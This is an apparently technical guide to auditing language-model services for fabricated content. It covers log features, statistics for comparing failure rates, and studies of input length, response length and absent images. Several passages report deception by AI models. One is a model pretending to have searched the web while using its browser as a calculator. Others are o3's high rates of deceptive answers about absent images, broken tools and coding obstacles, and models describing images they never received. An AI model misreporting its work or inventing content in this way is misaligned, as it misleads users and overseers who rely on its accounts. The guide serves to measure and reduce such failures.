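In the biographies, three models gave 2007 as the year Monperrus received his doctorate and two gave 2009, but the correct year is 2008. An error of one year can only produce 2007 or 2009, so if five models make such an error, at least three must agree. Three models also incorrectly listed him as a laureate of the European Research Council. This agreement is less likely to be a coincidence, although such an award is an obvious guess for a European researcher. Five models invented a name for his research group, and all five names were different.

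A phrase may also recur because it is common. If "industry guidance" appears as often in sound answers as in flagged ones, its repetition is not evidence of fabrication. The team should search the requests too, since the model may have copied a recurring item from an example in the template.

### When the same request runs again

A team can test whether a fabrication is stable by *replaying* the logged request, which means sending it to a model again. Replaying it several times unchanged shows how often the same fabrication comes back. The replays should use the logged temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. At a temperature of zero, a model gives almost the same output every time, so the team learns little from repetition.

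Spracklen and colleagues tested this as part of a much larger study. They ran 16 models, three from OpenAI and 13 open-source ones, on programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and on tasks that a model had written from descriptions of popular packages. This produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package name and ran each one ten more times, using four of the models:

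| Times the invented name came back in ten runs | Share of names |
|---|---|
| Every time | 43% |
| Two to nine times | 15% |
| Once | 3% |
| Never | 39% |

The study reports the first and last figures and a total of 58% for names that came back more than once. The other two figures can be calculated by subtraction.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how likely a model is to invent a particular name. If the name came back every time, its probability is at least 74% per run, with 95% confidence. If it never came back, its probability could still be up to 26%. The test also favors names that the model invents often, because a name had to appear in the original run to be included. The percentages therefore describe the inventions a team would find in a log, which include a larger share of stable ones than everything the model might invent.

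Citations seem to behave differently from package names. Naser ran each prompt three times. Of the citations a model gave in only one run, 28.6% matched a real publication, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in two or three. Most repeated citations were real, whereas most of the invented package names in the other study recurred, perhaps partly because a title has many more plausible variations than a package name. An invented title that changed by a word between runs may also have counted as two different citations, which would hide some repetition.

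Other factual errors can be very stable. Tan and colleagues asked models trivia and science questions and sampled 15 further answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones. Semantic entropy was almost useless for detecting the self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, it scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on self-consistent ones.

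An invention that recurs across runs suggests that the model assigns the item a high probability given that request. Such an invention is well suited to experiments because the team can edit the request and see whether the item disappears. If each run produces a different invention, checking for one particular item will catch little, so the team has to measure how often the model invents anything of that kind.

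### When different requests produce the same item

A team has to compare separate requests to see whether an invention occurs in more than one, since replaying a single request cannot show this. Of the 2.23 million package names that Spracklen and colleagues counted across all their samples, 440,445 (19.7%) were invented. These included 205,474 different names, so each appeared 2.1 times on average. That average is a poor measure of recurrence because the researchers asked for a list of packages twice per code sample, so a name could appear twice without occurring in a second sample.

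Churilov's 2026 replication gives a clearer picture. It used the same prompts with five newer models and ran each prompt once per model, so when one model repeated a name, it was mostly in answers to different prompts. The repetition was very uneven:

| | Different names | Mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented by all five models | 104 | 2,699 | 26 |
| Invented by one to four models | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |
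| Total | 2,282 | 6,363 | 2.8 |

Fewer than 5% of the fabricated names accounted for 42% of the mentions. A team that finds a similar pattern in its log could catch a large share of the fabrications by checking for a short list of known names, but would still need a general detector for the rest.

Most inventions are specific to one model. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Churilov suggests, but did not test, two explanations for the names that all five of the newer models invented: tutorials in the training data use informal package names, and models apply naming conventions too widely.

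A team with its own log can check which requests produce the same fabricated item. If the item recurs only when one request is rerun, that suggests a cause particular to that request, such as its wording or its document. If it appears in answers to different people about different documents, the cause may be something the requests share, such as a template or a subject, or the model itself. Sending the same requests to another model can help separate these causes. If the second model fabricates the same item, a quirk of the first model is a less likely explanation.

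### The smallest failure rate that an audit can detect

An audit that finds no cases of a failure does not show that the failure never happens. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

After finding no cases in 1,000 answers, the hypothetical service can rule out rates above about 0.3%. At 200,000 requests a month, there could still be up to 600 cases. If the detector finds only 80% of cases, the bound rises to 0.375%, or 750 cases a month. For a template with only 20 answers in the sample, the exact bound is 14%, so finding no cases is only weak evidence that the rate is low. The real bounds are higher still because several answers about the same document carry less information than the same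 number about different documents.

The bound rises further if an audit needs several cases before it recognises a pattern, or if it looks for many unknown patterns at once. Williams and colleagues faced both problems when they audited about 700,000 ChatGPT turns from March 2026 for new types of misbehaviour, as part of a project to predict such failures before a model's release. They required ten occurrences of a type and allowed for up to ten unknown types. To keep the total chance of missing any of them at 5%, they allowed each type a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The same calculation with weaker requirements shows what each one costs:

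| Occurrences required | Unknown types allowed for | Expected cases needed in the sample | Smallest detectable rate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 |

The audit found no new type of fabrication, but it could rule out only types that occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns. A type just below that rate would occur about 286 times in every ten million turns.

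Even this result assumes that the audit has perfect recall, meaning that it detects every new type that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The researchers report that the method would have caught one earlier type before release, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour. If the audit recognised only half of all cases and needed ten recognised cases to detect a type, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000.

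Whether a fabrication exceeds the threshold also depends on how broadly the team defines a type. Ten different invented clauses that each occur once per 100,000 turns would fall below it. If a reader groups them as "clause past the end", the combined rate is 10 per 100,000, well above the threshold.

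## Recording request features and estimating their association with failure

A team can use labelled outputs to work out how often a model fabricates. To find out which requests fail most often, it also needs to record each request's features. It can then compare failure rates between requests with and without a feature, estimate the comparison's precision, and check that the feature did not stand out merely because the team tested many features.

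### Which features to log

Most applications can record the features below. A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions an application sends ahead of the user's message. *Retrieved text* is material the application finds in a database and adds to the request. A *hash* is a short code computed from a text that changes if the text changes.

| Feature | How to obtain it | What often goes wrong |
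|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | The provider's count, plus separate counts for the question and the document | A single total hides which part was long |
| Turn number | Count the user's messages under the same conversation identifier | A time-out starts a new identifier and resets the count |
| Template and version | An identifier from the application, plus a hash of the fixed text | Someone edits the text but keeps the name |
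| Empty fields | Check each variable before it goes into the template | A blank arrives as "None", "N/A" or a space |
| Attachments | File type, size and number of characters extracted | A scanned file counts as attached although none of its text reached the model |
| Retrieved text | Identifiers, relevance scores and length of the passages | If the model runs its own searches while answering, the results are not a request-level feature |
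| Language | Run a language detector on the user's own words | English template text drowns out a short question in another language |
| System prompt | Full text or hash | An inserted date gives every day a new hash |
| Settings | Temperature, output limit and requested format | Defaults that the application never sends are missing from the log |
| Model version | The model name returned with the answer | The requested name may be an alias that the provider later points to a newer model |
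| Serving route | Provider, cloud platform, region and server address | The provider seldom reveals the hardware |

Many of these features already have standard names. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list from an open-source monitoring project, has fields for input tokens, conversation identifier, prompt name, system instructions, retrieved documents and temperature. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response. The project has moved the definitions to another repository, which has the current names. The list has no fields for turn number, language, empty fields or prompt version, so the application has to add them.

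According to OpenTelemetry, the input token count should include cached tokens, which the provider has stored from an earlier request. If the count left them out, a long contract could look short the second time an employee asked about it. OpenTelemetry also warns that messages may contain sensitive information, and it lets users truncate them. A team that truncates its logs should measure length, language and empty fields before doing so.

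The serving route, meaning the platform and servers that handle a request, is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which degraded the answers. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then sent more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two other faults overlapped with this one, and each caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the combined reports looked like random degradation. Anthropic does not say whether fabrications increased. A customer that used several platforms and logged which one served each request might have been able to locate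 the problem.

### Why output length is not on the list

A team can't use the length of an answer to decide in advance which answers need a human reader, because the length is unknown until the model has produced the answer. Length is also partly a result of fabrication, since describing an invented study takes several sentences, while a response of "I don't know" is short.

Controlling for output length can also hide a real difference between kinds of request. If the team compared only answers of equal length, the invented service's short-answer and report templates would appear equally reliable, even though an employee who requests a report is far more likely to receive a fabrication. Any length requirement in the request, such as an output token limit or an instruction to write a full report, is a request-level feature and belongs in the log.

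### Inferring a template that nobody logged

Many logs contain only the finished text sent to the model, with no template identifier. The fixed part of that text is usually still in the application's source code or version history. *LLM-SrcLog* (2025) recovers templates from source code for ordinary program logs, using a language model to read the code, join the fixed pieces of text and put a wildcard wherever a variable goes. A team can do the same for its prompt templates and then match each logged request against the resulting patterns.

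If the code is no longer available, the team can compare the requests to work out the template. *LUNAR* (2024), another method for program logs, gives a language model several similar log lines at once so that it can separate the constant words, which form the template, from the varying words, which fill its gaps. For requests to a language model, *From Prompts to Templates* (2025) classifies the gaps in real applications' templates by type and position, which may help to identify what a gap was for. An empty field shows up as two pieces of fixed text with nothing between them.

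Repeated content can look like fixed text in this comparison. If one employee asks 500 questions about the same contract, the contract will look like part of the template. Comparing requests from different employees helps prevent this. It is also easy to merge two versions of a template by accident when they differ by one sentence, and that sentence may be what changed the failure rate. Requests that match no pattern should form their own group, because leaving them out could remove the most unusual requests from the analysis.

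### One comparison in full

Suppose the invented service adds a third template for open questions, and employees send 40,000 requests through it in a month. The team calls a request long if its input exceeds a preset number of tokens. A request fails if the answer contains at least one fabrication.

| | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| Failures | 720 | 120 |
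| Failure rate | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The *risk ratio* is 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5, and the *risk difference* is 1.0 percentage point. Both are worth reporting, because the ratio would also be 1.5 for rates of 0.03% and 0.02%, which few teams would investigate. The difference can be used to calculate that there would have been 40 fewer failures that month if the long requests had failed at the short requests' rate. Although long requests failed at a higher rate, 720 of the 840 failures (86%) came from short ones.

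The precision of the difference depends on its standard error, which is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

where *p* is a group's failure rate and *n* its number of requests. Here it comes to 0.28 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 0.45 to 1.55 points. The corresponding interval for the ratio is about 1.24 to 1.81. The smaller group contributes 93% of the variance, so checking more short requests would hardly narrow the interval. It also covers only chance variation: a detector that raises more false alarms on long requests could produce the same gap.

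This formula relies on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small slices. If one of 60 requests fails, the formula gives an interval from −1.6% to 4.9%, although a rate can't be negative. An exact calculation gives 0.04% to 8.9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Several features at once

Long requests may also tend to be in a different language or come later in a conversation. Splitting the log by every combination of features soon leaves too few requests in each slice, because ten yes/no features make 1,024 combinations. *Logistic regression* avoids this by estimating each feature's association with failure while holding the other features in the model constant. It works with the *odds*, which are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and assumes that

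ln(odds of failure) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the value of a feature, such as 1 for long and 0 for short, and a program finds the coefficients *b* that fit the log best. With length as the only feature, we can calculate *b*₁ directly from the table. The odds of failure are 720/35,280 = 0.0204 for short requests and 120/3,880 = 0.0309 for long ones. The *odds ratio* is 1.52, and *b*₁ is its logarithm, 0.416.

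The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when failures are rare (here, 1.52 against 1.5), but the two differ a lot when failures are common. An odds ratio of 2.38 more than doubles a failure rate of 1%, to 2.35%, but raises a rate of 30% only to about 50%. The result is easier to interpret if the fitted model is used to predict each request's failure rate twice, with the feature present and with it absent, and the differences are averaged across requests.

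For a feature with many values, such as the number of input tokens, a single coefficient assumes that each additional thousand tokens multiplies the odds of failure by the same amount. If the failure rate is flat up to some length and then jumps, the coefficient will describe neither part well. Plotting the failure rate for bands of input length before fitting the model will show whether the assumption is reasonable.

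Two features *interact* if the association of one with failure depends on the other. The regression can include the product of the two features as an additional term to model this. Whether features interact can depend on whether the association is measured as a difference in rates or as an odds ratio. Suppose that long inputs raise the failure rate from 2% to 3% in English and from 4% to 6% in German. The difference is twice as large in German, but the odds ratios are almost the same (1.52 and 1.53), so the regression would show practically no interaction. With four equal groups, detecting an interaction as large as a feature's own effect takes about four times as many requests as detecting that effect.

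### Requests that fail together

The interval of 0.45 to 1.55 points assumes that every request is independent evidence. In practice, requests from the same employee often concern the same material and fail together. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a formula for the resulting loss of precision, known as the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

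Here *m* is the average number of requests per cluster. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if requests in the same cluster fail independently and 1 if they all fail or all succeed together. If the 4,000 long requests came from 400 employees, ten each, with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the requests carry about as much information as 1,430 independent ones. Even if the short requests are all independent, the interval widens to 0.10–1.90 points. At a correlation of 0.3, it would include zero.

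*Clustered standard errors* estimate the effect of the correlation from the data, so nobody has to guess it. They change the interval but not the estimated score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared them with ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

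The right cluster depends on what requests share. Turns of a conversation may be related for technical reasons as well as by subject. In Anthropic's routing fault, for example, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server as the first. If a feature belongs to the template, such as a sentence that tells the model to cite its sources, the template is the cluster. Comparing six templates that contain the sentence with six that don't gives in effect twelve observations, even if the templates were used for a million requests.

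Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. A service with only a few templates can instead give each template its own term in the regression and cluster by employee. This works for features that vary within a template, such as input length, but not for the sentence about citing sources, which never varies within a template.

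### Testing many features

A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the feature had no association with failure. Teams often treat a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. If a team tests 200 features that have no association with failure, about 10 will have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below 0.05/200 = 0.00025. Holm's method relaxes the limit slightly after each feature that passes, so it can find more associations. Both keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and keeps the average share of false findings among all findings below a chosen level *q*. To apply it, the team ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one in place *r* with *q* × *r*/200,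 and accepts every feature up to the last one that meets its limit.

Suppose the five smallest of 200 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.0014, 0.004 and 0.009. Without correction, all five pass. Benjamini–Hochberg with *q* at 10% sets limits of 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025, so only the first three pass, provided no later p-value meets its own limit. Under Holm's method, only the first passes. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually better for a team choosing what to investigate, since following a false lead wastes some time but missing a real one may be worse.

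The correction for multiple comparisons has to count every feature the team examined, including any cut-offs it tried and dropped. The Python library *evalci* (2026) corrects across all comparisons between models, not just the ones a user might want to report. The team also has to adjust for clustering before applying the correction. The difference between long and short requests has a p-value of about 0.0003 if all requests are independent and about 0.03 with the design effect of 2.8. A p-value of 0.03 would be a finding if length were the only feature tested, but not if it were the smallest p-value among 200 features.

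### How many requests a comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the 5% level, the team needs approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

requests in each group. The square in the denominator means that halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. The last column of the table uses the Bonferroni limit for 200 features:

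| Rates to tell apart | Requests per group, one planned comparison | Requests per group, one of 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% and 2.0% | 2,300 | 6,000 |
| 2.0% and 3.0% | 3,800 | 9,900 |
| 1.0% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 20,000 |
| 1.0% and 1.1% | 163,000 | 421,000 |

These numbers assume independent requests and correct labels. A design effect of 2.8 in both groups would raise the 7,700 to nearly 22,000, and detector errors would raise it further. Few teams can label that many answers by hand, so most can measure small differences only for fabrications that a cheap, accurate detector can find, such as a clause number past the end of a contract. For other types, it makes sense to test a few features they have reason to suspect.

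### Searching for slices automatically

When a team doesn't know which features to suspect, it can use *slice discovery* programs, which search for groups of requests with unusually high failure rates, often by trying combinations of features. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that early programs depended on metadata, so they could only find groups defined by features someone had recorded. Later programs can group failures by the similarity of their text, but a person then has to decide whether the failures in a group have anything in common. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Wald and colleagues let the program choose which errors to show that person. On several slices of a toxic-comment task, the program reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

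Any search for features associated with failure will find some, because the group with the highest failure rate ranks highest partly by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes a check called JANUS. The auditor first fixes a list of yes/no features without looking at the failures, then divides the labelled examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, the program calculates the difference in error rate between examples with and without each feature. It then shuffles the feature's labels among the examples to measure how large a difference arises by chance. If a feature's difference exceeds a threshold based on the shuffled versions, the program tests the feature on the holdout set, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

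In one test of this method, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to find a code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed three. The model got 58 of 160 questions wrong, with an error rate of 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the one-lookup questions. Six request features passed both stages, and five of them involved three-lookup questions.

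One of the five combinations is misleading. Questions with both long lookups and flattened tables (running text instead of rows) had an error rate of 57.5%, against 29.2% for all other questions. This is not evidence that flattened tables make long lookups harder, because the published rates imply that long lookups with ordinary tables failed 72.5% of the time. The combination passed only because every question in it had a long lookup. Repantis and colleagues warn against reading a combined slice as an interaction, and a regression with a separate term for each feature would have avoided that mistake.

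No feature passed on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. SliceLine, an existing slice discovery program, still found groups in the LongBench sample with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. In a separate analysis of the same sample, 20 of 34 features showed a difference of at least ten points on the discovery set. Only one, the density of names and similar phrases, had a p-value below 0.05, and its adjusted p-value was 0.28. Its difference shrank from 36 points on the discovery set to 5 on the holdout set.

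The holdout stage matters more than the shuffling method. Standard permutation tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction picked out the same six features and gave fewer false findings when the researchers removed all real associations from the data. With LongBench's features, JANUS reported at least one confirmed pattern in 8.5% of such trials, compared with 1.4% for the standard method.

Failing the check is weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter, because each half of the data had only 55 to 80 examples. In simulations of that size, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. Its success rate reached about 80% only when the true difference was 36 to 47 points. A service log has far more data, but a ten-point minimum would reject every feature in a service where 2% of requests fail. The team needs a smaller minimum difference and a holdout sample large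 enough to measure it.

The next few weeks of the log make a good holdout set because they also show whether a pattern lasts. If the team splits existing data instead, all requests from one employee or about one document should go into the same half. Otherwise, one repeated failure could appear in both halves and make a pattern look confirmed. Nobody should adjust a feature's definition after seeing the holdout results, because that turns the holdout set into another discovery set.

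### The J.P. Morgan study of query features

The largest published comparison of this kind comes from the bank J.P. Morgan. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relates 17 linguistic features of 369,837 queries from 13 public question-answering datasets to how often GPT-4o answered wrongly. Some questions were extractive, with the answer in a supplied passage, some were multiple choice, and the rest were "abstractive", meaning open-ended with no supplied material.

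The researchers had a model write six paraphrases of each query, then gave the paraphrases to GPT-4o. They labeled a query Safe if all six answers were right, Borderline if one to three were wrong, and Risky if at least four were wrong. Risky queries made up 8.0% of extractive questions, 23.1% of multiple-choice questions and 44.5% of open-ended questions. The labels are based on all wrong answers, not only fabrications.

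An answer counted as hallucinated if its automatically computed score exceeded 0.5. The score gave a weight of 0.6 to the verdict of a grading model, which compared the answer with a reference, and 0.4 to two measures of textual overlap. With those weights, the overlap measures can never change whether an answer counts as hallucinated, so any bias in the grading model carries over into the results. GPT-4o both answered the questions and labelled their 17 features, including how clear they were. The version used dates from August 2024 and is several generations behind current models.

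Watson and colleagues then fitted an ordinal logistic regression, a version of logistic regression for ranked categories. Its odds ratios describe the odds of falling into a worse category. They also calculated how much each yes/no feature changed the share of Risky queries after adjustment for the other features, the dataset and the type of task. Selected results were:

| Feature | Odds ratio | Queries with comparable counterparts | Adjusted change in Risky share |
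|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity ("Tell me about Tesla") | 2.38 | 81% | +21.2 points |
| Clause complexity | 1.76 | 97% | +10.3 points |
| Anaphora ("that one", with nothing to refer to) | 1.24 | 92% | +5.9 points |
| Words with several meanings | 1.10 | 100% | +1.4 points |
| Constraints such as a time or place | 1.05 | 98% | 0.0 points |
| Token length (scaled number, not yes/no) | 0.81 | – | – |
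| Answerability | 0.33 | 34% | Not estimated |

With this many queries, almost any association is statistically significant. For example, constraints such as a time or place had a p-value below 0.00001, although the adjusted change rounded to zero at one decimal place. The p-values are also probably too small, because many of the extractive questions share a passage. The stability of the main results is more persuasive than the p-values. The strongest features kept their direction when Watson and colleagues left out one dataset at a time.

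Longer requests were associated with lower risk, with an odds ratio of 0.81 for token length. The paper suggests that longer queries may provide helpful context, but the mix of tasks explains the result at least as well. The model used to estimate the odds ratio does not account for the dataset or the type of task, and the token count includes any supplied passage. Extractive requests are therefore long because they contain the passage with the answer, which also makes them easy. The share of Risky queries rose sharply with length among open-ended questions, but stayed low and flat among extractive ones. Pooling different kinds of task can reverse an association in this way.

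Number of clauses had an odds ratio of 0.77, while clause complexity, a closely related feature, had one of 1.76. Number of clauses, token length and two measures of sentence structure are correlated with each other, at up to 0.79. Correlations this strong make it hard to separate the features' effects in a regression, so their individual odds ratios are hard to interpret.

The third column of the table comes from an *overlap check*. For each feature, the researchers estimated each query's *propensity*, the probability that it would have the feature given its other features, its dataset and its type of task. If the propensity is close to 0 or 1, nearly all queries of that kind have the same value, so there is almost nothing to compare them with. The overlap is the share of queries with a propensity between 5% and 95%. Where the overlap was large enough, the researchers gave more weight to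 queries whose value was unusual for their kind, so that queries with and without the feature became alike in their other measured features. For lack of specificity, this gave a difference of 21.2 points. A second method, which compared queries within ten bands of similar propensity, gave 19.9 points. Both methods adjust only for what the researchers measured, and the researchers did not rewrite vague queries to see whether the answers improved.

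GPT-4o labelled 93% of the queries as answerable, meaning that they had a verifiable answer and did not ask for speculation or opinion. Answerability failed the check because the other features, the dataset and the type of task almost determined the label for about two thirds of all queries. Watson and colleagues therefore published no adjusted difference and treat answerability only as a correlate. An experiment to test its effect would also be hard to design, because making an unanswerable question answerable usually means asking a different question. The grading may have contributed to the association. The grading model had instructions to mark an answer wrong if the reference answer was missing, so any question without one would have counted as Risky whatever GPT-4o replied.

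## What has been found about length, structure and template

The J.P. Morgan study recorded the features of its queries but did not change them. Other researchers have lengthened the input, removed an image or switched the prompt, and measured how the outputs changed. Such results come closer to showing an effect if nothing else changed along with the feature, but in most of these studies something else did.

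### Longer inputs

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tests how the amount of text models receive affects how often they invent answers. Roig's method, RIKER, starts with a database of made-up facts. A program inserts these into fixed templates to produce the documents, so no language model writes any of the text and Roig knows the right answer to every question.

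Roig's fabrication rate measures how often a model gets a question wrong when the documents don't contain the answer. Some of these questions ask about something that none of the documents mentions, so any specific answer is invented. Others ask for an optional detail that a particular document leaves out. A specific answer to one of these could also be a detail copied from the wrong document, which would be an ordinary error rather than a fabrication.

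Roig ran 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on inputs of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Each model answered at four temperatures, eight times at each, and the whole study used 172 billion tokens. The lowest rates in the table below are Roig's headline figures. The medians follow from the published results for each model, at its best temperature and on its best hardware:

| | 32K | 128K | 200K |
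|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| Lowest rate | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next) |
| Median of all models tested | 25.8% | 30.1% | 41.0% |
| Median of the 11 models tested at every length | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

The median rate across all models rises steadily with input length, but partly because many models could not accept the longer inputs and dropped out. Among the 11 models that Roig tested at every length, the median hardly changed between 32K and 128K, then almost doubled at 200K. Only one of the five models that stayed below 10% at 128K, Qwen3 Next, was tested at 200K, so Roig's finding that no model stayed below 10% at 200K might not hold for the other four.

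All 11 models fabricated more often at 200K than at 32K, but the increase ranged from 0.7 points for a small Qwen model to 62.5 points for GLM 4.6. The rate didn't always rise steadily. GLM 4.7's fell from 16.3% to 10.4%, then rose to 46.7%. Of the 26 models with results at both 32K and 128K, 19 got worse and seven got better, with a median change of about 4 points. Some of these changes are probably noise, since one model scored 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type.

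Roig controlled input length experimentally, but longer inputs also contained more documents, and so more names and details that a model could mistake for the missing one. The set of questions seems to have changed too. With eight runs per setting, the published rates fit 126 no-answer questions at 32K, 180 at 128K and 233 at 200K. If those counts are right, GLM 4.5's rate of 1.19% at 32K means 12 invented answers out of 1,008, which could all come from two questions that the model repeatedly got wrong. A cleaner test would keep the question and its document the same and add only irrelevant text.

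Some models also repeated themselves on long inputs until they hit the output limit, mostly at a temperature of zero. At an input length of 200K, this happened in 2.59% of GLM 4.7's responses at temperature 0 and in 0.05% at temperature 1. Temperature had less effect on fabrication. In 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware, a temperature above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate, usually by a small margin.

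Hardware made little difference, with one exception. At 32K and a temperature of zero, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.4% of the time on one type of server and 6.4% on another. Roig suspects that the two servers ran different versions of the serving software, which is another reason to log the serving route.

The choice of model mattered far more. At 32K, the models' lowest fabrication rates ranged from 1.2% to 78.3%. A model's skill at finding facts poorly predicted its fabrication rate. When the answer was in a single document, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.5% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%, but GLM fabricated answers to 3.4% of the no-answer questions and Llama to 49.5%.

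These rates apply only to questions without an answer, so the rate in a service's log also depends on how common such questions are. Suppose the invented document-question service ran Qwen3 Next, and 5% of the questions about short documents asked for something the document did not contain. At Qwen3 Next's 32K rate of 7.04%, 0.35% of all answers about short documents would contain a fabrication of this kind. Long documents might raise the rate to 10.25%, but they also contain more information, so perhaps only 3% of the questions about them would lack an answer. In that case, 0.31% of answers about long documents would contain such a fabrication. The logged rate would be slightly lower for long documents, even though the model handled missing answers worse.

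### Longer responses

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) studied the length of the response instead. They gave 856 chest X-rays to six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In separate prompts, they asked each model to describe all the findings in an image, say whether one named finding was present, and give possible diagnoses. A program compared the 15,408 responses with 12 labels taken from the radiologists' reports.

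Responses with an error averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without. Wang and Li used AUC to measure how well length predicts errors. AUC here is the chance that a random response with an error is longer than a random one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Responses included | AUC of response length |
|---|---|
| All | 0.782 |
| Possible diagnoses | 0.789 |
| Description of all findings | 0.645 |
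| One named finding | 0.449 |

Response length did not help predict errors for questions about one named finding. The overall figure for length is high partly because these questions got short responses with fewer errors, while requests for diagnoses got long responses that nearly always contained an error. Pooling templates that differ in this way would produce an association between length and errors even if length predicted nothing within any single template.

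Wang and Li argue that response length captures most of the predictable risk. In a regression, adding the type of prompt, the model's stated confidence and the complexity of the image raised the AUC only from 0.843 to 0.858. But response length largely indicates which prompt a model received, so adding the prompt type was unlikely to help much.

Errors in this study also include omissions, where the response left out a finding on the radiologist's list. But omissions do not explain the association with length. The AUC was still 0.790 on the 153 normal X-rays, where there was nothing to omit and the program could flag only invented findings. That figure again combines all three prompts.

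The best single response-length cut-off was 745 characters. Flagging every longer response would have caught 68.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the sound responses. The same cut-off would catch few errors in responses to questions about one finding, since every model's responses to those questions averaged less than 400 characters.

### Requests that assume something absent

A request can presuppose something that isn't there, such as a chart that the user forgot to attach. RIKER's no-answer questions do this with text. OpenAI did it with images in the test described earlier. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the launch announcement, o3 gave confident answers about the absent images 86.7% of the time. The test was one of four that compared o3 with gpt-5-thinking:

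| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about absent images: deceptive answers | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with broken tools: deceptive answers | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle: deceptive answers | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable or unclear questions: share recognised | 44% | 53% |

gpt-5-thinking improved because OpenAI trained it on tasks that had been made impossible, for example by deleting important content from the request or switching off a tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The first three tests closely resemble that training. The fourth uses AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable, ill-posed and underspecified questions from other researchers, on which the model improved by only nine points. Training a model to notice a missing image evidently helps it less with noticing other missing information.

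Later tests found much higher rates for absent images too. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 subject areas and sent them without the images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. This is compatible with OpenAI's 9% because the tests differed. Asadi and colleagues asked about many kinds of image, averaged over several models, and counted any description given without a sign of doubt, whereas OpenAI used one set of questions about charts and counted answers that a grader considered deceptive. The 9% therefore can't serve as an estimate for a service whose users ask about other images.

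The wording around the question also mattered. When Asadi and colleagues added instructions like those evaluators commonly use, most models described the absent image 90% to 100% of the time. The image was missing both with and without these instructions, so the extra text must have raised the rate. In another comparison, GPT-5.1 answered questions posed either as if the image were there or with an instruction to guess because it was missing. When told to guess, it answered more cautiously and got fewer questions right.

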